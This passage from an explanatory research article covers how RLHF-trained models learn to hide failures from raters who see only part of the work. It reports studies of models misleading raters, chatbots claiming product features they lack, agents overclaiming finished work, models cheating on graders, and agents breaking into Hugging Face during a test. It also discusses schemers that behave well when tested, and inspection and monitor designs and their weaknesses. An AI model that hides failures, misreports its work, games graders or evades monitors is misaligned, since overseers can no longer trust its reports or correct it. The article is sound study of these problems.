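| The outcome the rater intended | 3.5 | 3.0 | never |

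An agent that seeks the approval of a fully informed rater makes the same choice as one that seeks intended value, because this example defines the true return as what the rater would think of the outcome if they knew everything. Its choice doesn't depend on whether anyone will actually find out. The two agents would choose differently only where an informed rater would still judge badly, as Cotra's fifteenth-century Church might have judged an AI's astronomy.

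If developers correct only half of the scores for failures they discover, hiding is worth 4.5 − 0.75d, which stays above 3.5 even if discovery is certain, so the agent keeps hiding failures. Developers could make up for rare discovery with a heavier penalty. If they subtract k points from the true value of a discovered failure, hiding is worth 4.5 − 0.5d(3 + k), and the agent stops hiding when d exceeds 2/(3 + k). With k = 17, any chance of discovery above 10% is enough. But a heavier penalty also gives the agent more reason to lower d by concealing failures better.

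An agent that wants reward on the episode has reason to care about a corrected score only if the correction comes before training uses the score. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single conversation or transcript. If developers hold the score back until they have checked, the episode gets only the corrected score, so the agent has to take the check into account. A correction made after training has used the first score doesn't change the reward that episode received.

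Some agents might also care about reward in later episodes. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders concludes that it isn't obvious which kind near-future training will produce, but thinks agents that want reward only in the current episode are the most likely, because reinforcement learning favors them. Agents that care about later episodes might survive if the pressure against them is weak, or if they behave well in training to protect their goal, which Anders considers moderately likely.

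An agent with the longer view is not necessarily more honest. Suppose that the only result of a discovery in Example A is that the rater becomes so suspicious that hiding errors no longer scores better than logging them. The agent averages 4.5 per episode by hiding errors until the discovery, and 3.5 by logging them afterward. An agent that logged its errors from the start would have averaged 3.5. Losing the rater's trust therefore only removes an advantage that the honest agent never had, so deterring the agent takes a corrected score or a penalty.

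Correcting a score can help even when the agent ignores the correction. The lower score makes training reinforce hiding less, whatever the agent's motive. However, correction also removes a way to tell the agents apart. If scores are final, an agent that starts logging its errors when discovery becomes likely probably cares about the rater's opinion, because a reward agent would have kept hiding them. But if developers correct every score, both agents start logging at that point.

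To run that test, developers would have to tell the agent truthfully that its score won't change and that somebody will check the installation anyway, and the agent would have to believe them. A schemer would also start logging, since being caught could end its deployment.

### Why an assistant with good aims may hide things

So far the intended-value agent has logged every error, but good aims don't guarantee openness. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study whether an assistant with no goal except its user's would ever have a reason to restrict what the user sees.

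In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn it. In the partially observable version, each of them sees only part of the world. Both can act, in turn or at the same time, and an action may change the world, what the other one sees, or both. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each, and an optimal pair gives the highest expected reward. Unlike the rater in the earlier examples, who only gives a score, the person makes choices that affect the outcome.

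The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action when another would have given the person a more informative view, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One view is more informative than another if the second could be produced from the first alone. For example, a complete list is more informative than a shortened copy, because someone with the complete list can make the copy by crossing out entries, but those entries can't be restored from the copy.

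In these games, the assistant's best policy is often to be open. In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its errors. The harm of a hidden failure comes from the user having to decide without knowing whether the installation worked, whereas in Example A it was a number, r, that the researchers added to the reward.

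Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes. If the assistant does know something the user doesn't, every optimal pair may require it to interfere. Their main example is again about CUDA. A user asks for a list of the ten versions. Some are available, and some of those are compatible with the user's other software. Installing an available, compatible version is worth 1 point and anything else is worth 0. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible, and all it can do is remove versions from the list before the user sees it.

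Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. If the assistant shows the whole list, the user can only guess, and succeeds one time in three. If it removes the four incompatible versions, the user succeeds every time. Removing entries counts as interference, because the user could have made the shorter list from the longer one if told what to cross out. An optimal assistant still removes the incompatible versions, and the user doesn't have to know, because they can treat the list as complete and install anything on it.

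The assistant filters the list because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. Here, the assistant would show all six versions and say which two work. They don't think this rules out useful interference in practice, because reading messages takes time and effort, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. A user who wants a working installation may prefer two good options to six options and an explanation.

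The filtered list may or may not hide information, depending also on what the user knows about the assistant. A user who knows that it removes incompatible versions can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, for whole policies, and prove that at least one optimal pair of policies always avoids this kind of interference. By this definition, an assistant can interfere by doing nothing. If it knows that a door is locked and the user could see it try the handle, not trying the handle withholds information.

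The same reasoning explains why they use the word "interference" instead of "deception". A person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what is happening, though with less certainty than a full view would allow. Knowing the policy is a demanding condition, much like the one under which J_obs equals J. A user who doesn't know about the filter will wrongly believe that the four missing versions are unavailable. But this isn't deceptive inflation, because a user who guesses the outcome from the list will, if anything, underestimate it.

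An assistant may also interfere to learn what its user wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers, and the assistant will later choose one for them. The user cares a lot about whether a computer runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), and a little about who made the CPU. If both computers run on CPUs, the user's choice reveals only which CPU maker they prefer. The assistant can alter the display so that one computer appears to have a GPU, and the choice then reveals whether the user prefers a GPU or a CPU.

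In the paper's example, the user gets 1 point for a favored computer now and 10 for a favored kind later. If each preference is equally likely, an assistant that leaves the display alone will guess right half the time and give the user 1 + 5 = 6 points on average. Altering the display gives the user half a point less now, because they are no longer choosing by CPU maker, but it guarantees the later 10, for a total of 10.5. The assistant alters the display entirely for the user's benefit, but few people would call that openness, because a user who takes the display at face value has picked a GPU computer that doesn't exist.

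This reason for interference disappears if the user and assistant can message each other, since the user can then state the preference. In principle, it also disappears without messages if the user plays optimally. The user could pick the computer on the left to mean "GPU" and the one on the right to mean "CPU", but they would have to agree on this code with the assistant beforehand and ignore which computer they actually prefer. Asking is the obvious remedy when there is only one decision. Emmons and colleagues are more concerned with assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

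The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two options for a command. The better one is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. The assistant can show the full manual, which reveals which option is better and by how much, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better. The user follows the same chess-style formula as the raters, so they choose reliably when the difference in value is large and less reliably when it is small.

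With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average, and the user picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. With the manual, the user picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 and only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The manual does worse because the user learns from it when the choice hardly matters, and then chooses carelessly. The gap is only 0.07 points, and it depends on the kind of mistakes people make. For a user half as sensitive to differences in value, the same formula gives 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary, so the assistant should show the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who chooses almost at random always does at least as well with more information. A user who never made mistakes would pick the better option either way, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer the summary.

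To see how these pressures combine, they simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them and can hide products from the user. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5. When it could see two second numbers and the user chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself. Hiding that many did more harm as the user became more careful, because it kept the user from using what they knew. When the assistant could see none of the second numbers, every product it hid lowered the average result. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant saw more of those numbers.

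These results concern optimal policies, and computing an optimal pair of them is intractable in general. The simulation covers one game and uses a formula in place of a person. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to later work. They suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

### Reading a goal from a single act

Removing the incompatible versions from the list is bad evidence about an agent's goals because all three agents would do it. A user whose installation works is pleased and gives a high score, so a reward agent and an approval agent have as much reason to remove those versions as an assistant that shares the user's aims. Hiding a failed installation is better evidence, since it pleases the user only while they don't know about it.

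These numbers, again invented, show how much hiding a failure reveals about an agent's goal. Suppose a developer thinks that the three goals are equally likely and that each agent follows the prediction in the table nine times in ten. The intended-value agent might occasionally suppress an error message to keep a log short, and the other two might occasionally fail to think of hiding a failure. If the agent hides a failure, the probability that it has the intended goal falls from 33% to about 5%. The other two goals rise to about 47% each, because agents with either goal are equally likely to hide a failure.

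If the agent logs the failure instead, the probability of the intended goal rises to about 82%, but only if the agent could have hidden the failure, knew how to and didn't expect a check. If the rater sees the complete log, all three agents log their errors and the probability stays at 33%. If the score is final but the agent expects the user to discover a hidden failure nine times in ten, an approval agent that cares about the user's final opinion will also log it. One honest log then puts the intended goal and this kind of approval at about 47% each, and makes the reward agent unlikely.

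A schemer that suspects a test would also log its errors, which makes all of these estimates less certain.

According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, agents that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated them. The two agents that hide CUDA failures are an example. After release, the approval agent still has a user whose opinion it wants, so it should keep hiding failures. The reward agent may have no score to pursue, and Redwood Research considers its behavior in that situation ambiguous, though it might act as if it were still in training.

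## Checking the predictions against trained models

A model may report success after a failure because training rewarded such reports and made them more common. It may be trying to get a high score or someone's approval, in which case its reports should change once false ones no longer help. Or it may have mistaken the failure for a success. The false report looks the same in every case, so an experiment has to record something else, such as how often the model made false reports before training, what information it had, or whether its behavior changes with its incentives.

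### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approved a model's work and how often the work was correct, before and after training. For work that is either right or wrong, the approval rate is J_obs and the rate of correct work is J. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The study is out of date as a guide to what models can do, but it remains one of the few that tested the theory on people.

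In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

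Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, and once with a reward model that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Raters wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with raters' judgments almost as well as raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

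Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Raters earned more money for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
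| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than tossing a coin.

The identity J_obs − J = E+ − E− shows where the extra approval came from. The raters' error rate is E+ (wrong but accepted) plus E− (right but rejected). If we treat correctness in the programming task as exactly level, E+ rose by about 14 points and E− by almost nothing, so practically all the new approval went to wrong programs. This is deceptive inflation, with the model before training as the reference policy. In the first row, the same calculation gives a rise of about 11 points in E+ and 5 in E−, so raters there also became worse at recognizing right answers.

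Less careful rating doesn't explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues also trained a control model with true correctness as the reward. Its answers improved, and raters missed its mistakes far less often. The difference therefore came from the flaw in the feedback rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

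Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, although training had never used those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier model's program, whose mistake was easy to spot, passed 58.3% of the official tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that a program built to handle two easy inputs will handle other easy inputs too, so the experiment does not show that the models wanted to fool anyone.

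The raters were also not much better than chance before any training, with an error rate above 40%. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people well over three minutes, so more time or better tools might have shrunk the effect. Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the study doesn't show by how much.

### What a chatbot claims when the truth is bad or unknown

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to the shopping chatbots they had trained on immediate ratings for their hindsight study. They wanted to know whether the chatbots had become confused about the products or indifferent to whether their claims were true. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

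The experiment used 1,200 shopping conversations, each in three versions that differed only in what the chatbot could read about the cheapest product. In one version the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the list left this unspecified. A second language model then classified what the chatbot told the customer. These figures are for Llama-3-8B.

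| What the chatbot could read | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row the chatbot had the correct answer in front of it, so plain error is a poor explanation for a rise from 12% to 68%. To check what the chatbot "knew", Liang and colleagues asked it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability p that it gave to the statement being true. Their Bullshit Index is

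1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and whether the chatbot made the claim to the customer. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs and near 1 when the two have nothing to do with each other. A liar who always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly kept its grasp of the facts and became less committed to reporting them.

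This measure treats a multiple-choice answer as a belief. But the chatbot also learned to produce that answer, and a network could easily learn to answer multiple-choice questions differently from customers' questions. Even then, the model had the information it needed to reply honestly, and training with immediate ratings taught it not to use that information when talking to a buyer.

An approval agent with a customer who can't check would claim the feature every time. The trained chatbot came close when the feature was unspecified, but in about a quarter of cases it still disclosed that a product lacked the feature. This looks more like a partly learned tendency to say yes than a worked-out plan to please the customer.

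Some misleading statements also became more harmful after training. "Paltering" means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering was associated with a loss in the customer's true utility, on a scale from −1 to 1, of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The loss associated with unsupported claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after. A rater who checked the chatbot's sentences one by one would miss the paltering, since each sentence is true. These figures are less certain than those in the table because they come from a regression and people often disagreed about which replies were paltering.

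### Missing images, broken tools and impossible tasks

By 2025 developers were running such tests on their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety tests of the model, counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI explains, as the theory does, that a model can learn to trick fallible graders because successful tricks earn high reward. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't.

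OpenAI tried to change what the feedback rewarded by giving the new model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, a coding agent lacked network access or hardware. In others, the web browser returned error codes, or the user asked about a missing image. OpenAI then compared the share of each of the two models' responses that a classifier judged deceptive.

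| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI published no version of GPT-5 trained without these rewards, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the rewards' effect. But the reductions are large and occur where the theory predicts. The three tests closely resemble the situations OpenAI trained on. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of them, and o3 declined 44%.

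All three agents would behave better under this training. A reward agent admits failure when admissions score well, an approval agent admits it when the rater likes admissions, and an intended-value agent has no reason to hide it. A lower rate of deception therefore shows that developers can change the behavior by changing the reward, but it is weak evidence of which goal, if any, the model has acquired.

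OpenAI also used a second model to look for deception in a large sample of conversations representative of real traffic. This model read the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a test on labeled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags would be lower in real traffic if deception is rarer there than in the labeled set.

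Rates like these depend heavily on the definition. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, ran GPT-5 on an impossible coding task. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model acted covertly in 57% of runs under the group's initial definition of deception, but in only 2.1% under a stricter one. A developer could report either number in good faith, so comparing models under the same definition is much more informative than any one model's rate.

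In 2026 OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking and added two categories of deception it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, a successor to GPT-5: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. Rewarding honest admissions in some situations had evidently not prevented deception in others. OpenAI similarly cautioned, in a revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a later flagship model, that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

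### Work reported as finished

A user who asks an agent to review forty files usually reads the agent's report, not the log of which files it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two. Agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted in the files, so trusting their reports could leave a user with undetected defects.

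The agents' claims that they had done a full review contradicted records in their own working context. An innocent error is therefore less likely but still possible, because an agent may lose track of what it has read during a long task. The tests also didn't involve training, so they can't show whether feedback taught the agents to overclaim.

Many false reports from coding agents look more like ordinary mistakes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the misleading claims overstated what the work had achieved, most often by describing incomplete work as complete. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to a branch in the main project instead of the branch in a contributor's own copy that the user meant. Another changed a form so that users could pick a domain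 from a menu and reported that all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still required typing. An agent that fully shared the user's aims could have written either report if it had misunderstood the task.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned nothing useful. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signaled a failure. An agent that hid failures on purpose would have just as much reason to hide a clearly marked one, so this pattern suggests that the agents were making mistakes rather than hiding failures. None of the nine production prompts the researchers audited included instructions for handling a tool failure.

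Some false deliverables take more effort. When researchers at the Center for AI Safety gave agents freelance jobs, they noticed that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, according to the technology news site IT Brew. A client who sees only the picture is in the same position as the rater who watched the robot hand through one camera. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the center's CheatBench test gave Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating and Grok 78%. In a different test by the startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gaps this wide between models of the same generation suggest that cheating depends largely on how each company trains its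 models, and not only on their ability.

### A style that raters like, or a goal

Most of these results can be explained without assuming that the model has goals. People who finish a job say that it is done, and raters like answers that sound confident and complete. A network trained on people's writing and raters' feedback will tend to end a job by saying it is done, whether or not it is. On this view, the model has learned only how a good report reads, and it makes false claims because it copies that form without checking the facts.

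Some of the best support for this view comes from *Empty Commitments* (2026), which tested four openly available models that had no tools. In 37.2% of responses, the model promised something it had no means of doing, such as sending a reminder the next day. In a further 8.7%, it claimed to have done something it had not done. An empty promise of a reminder seems much more like something a helpful assistant would say than part of a plan. A rater would probably like the promise, because the reminder's absence only becomes apparent the next day.

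Simple instructions also help, as one would expect if the false reports were a habit. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) deliberately blocks a task and examines what the model tells the user afterward. A rule requiring models to report the evidence they actually had was associated with far fewer unsupported claims, while the responses stayed useful. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. But a reward agent or an approval agent would also obey such a rule if it expected someone to enforce it.

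In Wen and colleagues' study, training changed the substance of the model's work to fit the check, not just its style. The trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which few raters would choose for their looks. The programs scored well because of how they performed on easy inputs. Raters' liking for confident prose would not produce that change. Trial and error would be enough to explain it, as it was for the robot hand, without assuming the model had a goal.

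Newer and more capable models show evidence of something closer to a goal. When a model's chain of thought describes the work as unfinished but its answer describes it as finished, the false claim is neither an error nor a stock phrase. OpenAI's monitor looked for this conflict. Liang and colleagues also found that models adapt to incentives described in the prompt. When they told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, unsupported claims rose by about 26 points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training. A fixed style would not change with the prompt in this way, though the assistants may only have been doing what the prompt appeared to ask.

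Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A habit of sounding finished explains a denial less easily than it explains an unprompted "done".

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. One would expect that motive in a reward agent.

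OpenAI's Astra card also has a section on "metagaming", where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes occasional cases in which the model reasoned internally about how a grader would score it, and even about hiding things, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers found no coherent misaligned goal in the model. A model can sometimes consider its grader without organizing all its behavior around it, so these observations make the reward agent and the approval agent more plausible as descriptions of particular episodes than of whole models.

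Varying the chance of discovery would test the explanations more directly. A model that has only learned a style should write the same report whether or not someone will check the work next week, while an agent that cares about the rater's final opinion should write different reports in the two cases. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues varied the chance of discovery in their experiments on misleading claims.

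### Failures that models disclosed

In the table of predictions, the reward agent and the approval agent hide every error that the rater can't see. Trained models are less consistent. In the file-review tests, the final report disclosed the gap in 4% to 41% of incomplete runs, depending on the model, although a user who read only the report would not have noticed if the agent had left it out. The models without tools openly declined in 41.2% of their responses, more often than they made empty promises.

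An admission is weak evidence of a good goal if the agent expected to be checked or rewarded for admitting, as current commercial models may well expect. OpenAI has rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, so a reward agent would now admit failure too. The notes on Claude Mythos Preview report dramatic reductions in misleading claims about its own actions, but they also report that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioral audit. A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to be honest whatever its goal.

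The shopping chatbots offer a cleaner case, because customers could not check the claims before rating them. Training on these immediate ratings made Llama-3-8B less likely to disclose that a feature was missing or unspecified. When a feature was unspecified, the model said that it didn't know in 62.3% of conversations before the training and 9.7% after. When the product lacked the feature, the model said so in 61.9% of conversations before the training and 25.8% after.

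## Showing the rater more

The obvious remedy for partial observability is to show raters everything the agent saw and did, such as the shopping chatbot's product list. But a full record can take hours to read, while a summary takes a minute. Developers can reduce the reading time by inspecting only some episodes, combining a few careful ratings with many quick ones, or having another model read the record.

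### How often to inspect

In the earlier calculations, whether a user discovered a hidden failure depended on chance. With random inspection, developers choose the probability of finding one. They fully check a randomly chosen share *a* of episodes and correct the scores before training uses them.

In Example A, with an even chance of success and a half-suspicious rater, the earlier threshold for penalized discoveries then becomes an inspection rate. If a proven hidden failure scores its true value of −5 minus a fine F, hiding stops paying once a exceeds

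2/(3 + F),

which is two thirds with no fine and one tenth with a fine of 17. If an inspection costs ten times as much as a quick rating, adding inspections at the first rate makes feedback 7.7 times as expensive, and at the second rate only twice as expensive.

Developers can also inspect more selectively. In this example, a log with a success message or an admitted failure leaves nothing out, so only logs that show just the drivers need checking. Once the agent logs its errors, such logs disappear, and developers rarely have to carry out the threat of inspection. This saves less work in longer tasks, where nearly every log leaves something out.

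The most important assumption is that an inspection reveals the truth. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programmers could read and run each program in full but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's incorrect ones. If an inspector recognizes only half of the hidden failures, the required inspection rate doubles, to 20% with a fine of 17. If the agent can edit the record, the inspector sees only what the agent left in it. Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show harm that comes later.

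The agent must also be unable to predict which episodes developers will inspect; otherwise it can be honest in those episodes and hide failures in the rest.

The formula also assumes that training averages numerical scores, whereas RLHF usually collects comparisons. A comparison shows which of two episodes the rater prefers, but it can't fully convey the size of a large fine. Suppose a rater compares a hidden failure with an admitted one. Without an inspection, the values are −2 and −4, and by the chess-style formula the rater prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. With an inspection and a fine of 17, the values are −22 and −4, and the rater almost never prefers the hidden failure. If one hidden failure in ten is inspected, the rater prefers hidden failures 79% of the time overall, so a reward model fitted to these choices will still give them the higher reward.

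The rater starts to prefer admitted failures only when inspections cover about 43% of hidden ones. A larger fine wouldn't lower that threshold, because the rater already rejects every exposed failure. Developers who rely on rare inspections and heavy fines should therefore subtract the fine from the score directly.

### Cheap and costly ratings

Developers can also use a few full inspections to train a model that judges the remaining episodes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* suggests looking for the best mix of expensive ratings based on full observation and cheap ones based on partial observation, and cites a study of how to split such a budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer binary questions from standard language tests, using cheap labels first and expensive ones afterward.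 The expensive labels were the tests' own answers, priced at a notional $1 each. The cheap ones came from a much smaller model and were priced at $0.10 each.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With a small budget, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because even they pushed the model in the right direction. After enough of them, spending more on cheap labels helped less than spending the same money on costly ones. At $257, the best mix split the money about evenly between the two. The largest budget bought enough costly labels to train the model without any cheap ones.

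Larger models needed fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, 1,024 costly labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted, though Mallen and Belrose caution that the service may explain part of this result. If the trend holds, a small number of careful ratings should bring out more of what models know as they improve.

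It is less clear that the mix would work for an agent whose raters see only part of its work. The cheap labels contained a small model's mistakes, and nobody was trying to exploit those mistakes. The rater in Example A overrates a hidden failure every time, so more cheap ratings would repeat the error instead of averaging it out. Reinforcement learning also steers the agent toward behavior that the cheap ratings score too highly, and costly ratings bought at the start may include few examples of that behavior. Developers would have to keep buying costly ratings as the policy changes, just like Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons in 2017.

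Accuracy also depends on which questions get the costly ratings. Mallen and Belrose spent them on the questions where the model's predictions were least confident after the cheap stage, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget. In Example A, that method could miss the cases that most need checking, because a judge trained on ratings from misled raters may predict with high confidence that a hidden failure is harmless.

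The judge also has to read more than the raters do. If it reads only the log, a costly rating that exposes a hidden failure will lower its score for every log that shows only the drivers, including those of an agent that honestly stopped. If it reads the full record, it can learn to distinguish an agent that hid a failure from one that honestly stopped. Mallen and Belrose tested none of this. They used no reinforcement learning, and they say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that are hard for human experts.

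### A monitor that learns along with the agent

A model can read every record, which no developer could pay people to do. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, a recent preprint by Hanxiao Li and colleagues, applies this idea in a game between two models, an agent and a monitor. The agent does a task and gets a reward from an evaluator who judges only part of what happened. The monitor then reads the whole record and reports either that the agent was deceptive or that it found no deception.

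A fixed verifier scores the monitor's output, giving +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −c for a false accusation or a missed deception. The monitor tries to maximize this score. The agent's payoff is the evaluator's reward minus λ times the score, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor inspects every episode, but the evaluator never sees its findings, so they affect the agent only through the penalty. Developers could instead show the monitor's report to the rater and let the rater decide, but a busy rater might simply accept it.

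Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor gives the highest-scoring response to any record it might receive, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. They prove that every such equilibrium is honest under three conditions. The verifier makes no mistakes, at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and every deceptive policy satisfies

λ × (average verifier score) > (J_obs − J for the deceptive policy) − (J_obs − J for the honest one).

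The expected penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors. In Example A, that gain is 1.5. If c is 1 and the monitor exposes the hidden failures, which occur in half of the episodes, the average score is 0.5, so λ has to exceed 3. Any λ above 2 is enough to deter the agent, though, because hiding errors earns only 1.0 more than logging them. The condition is stricter because it leaves out the 0.5 in true value that hiding loses.

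The verifier can make some mistakes without breaking the guarantee. For any record, the right response scores at least c more than a wrong one, since the smallest gap is between 0 for correctly clearing an honest agent and −c for falsely accusing it. Suppose the verifier's average score for any response can be off by up to ε. In the worst case, the right response loses ε and the wrong one gains ε, so the right one still scores higher if ε is less than c/2. The penalty must also be large enough to allow for these errors.

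In training, the monitor learns faster than the agent. In each round, the agent attempts each task five or eight times. The monitor trains on those records while the agent stays fixed, then writes new responses to them. The agent then trains once on its reward minus the penalty. To make an accusation, the monitor must quote the agent's behavior and the evidence against it word for word and explain the conflict in one sentence. A simple program rejects quotations that aren't in the record, and the verifier then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Only positive scores affect the agent, so it doesn't gain from a false accusation. The proof that this procedure converges assumes idealized conditions, and Li and colleagues call convergence in practice an open problem.

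### Results on three tasks

The agents were small open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, far from the frontier in 2026. In the role-play task, the agent had a private work log showing that it had done something wrong, such as deliberately leaving backdoors in a customer's code, and the customer then asked why their website had been hacked. In the search task, the agent answered factual questions and could use a staff-only lookup tool that gave the correct answer. In the shopping task, two forbidden tools made it easier to find the right product. The search and shopping rewards depended only on the result. In role-play, the reward model was given everything, including the work log, but could still miss a subtle evasion.

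These results are for Qwen3-8B, the largest agent.

| Training | Role-play: deception rate | Search: correct without the forbidden tool | Shopping: successful without the forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Task reward and general safety ratings | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
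| Fixed monitor that writes accusations | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
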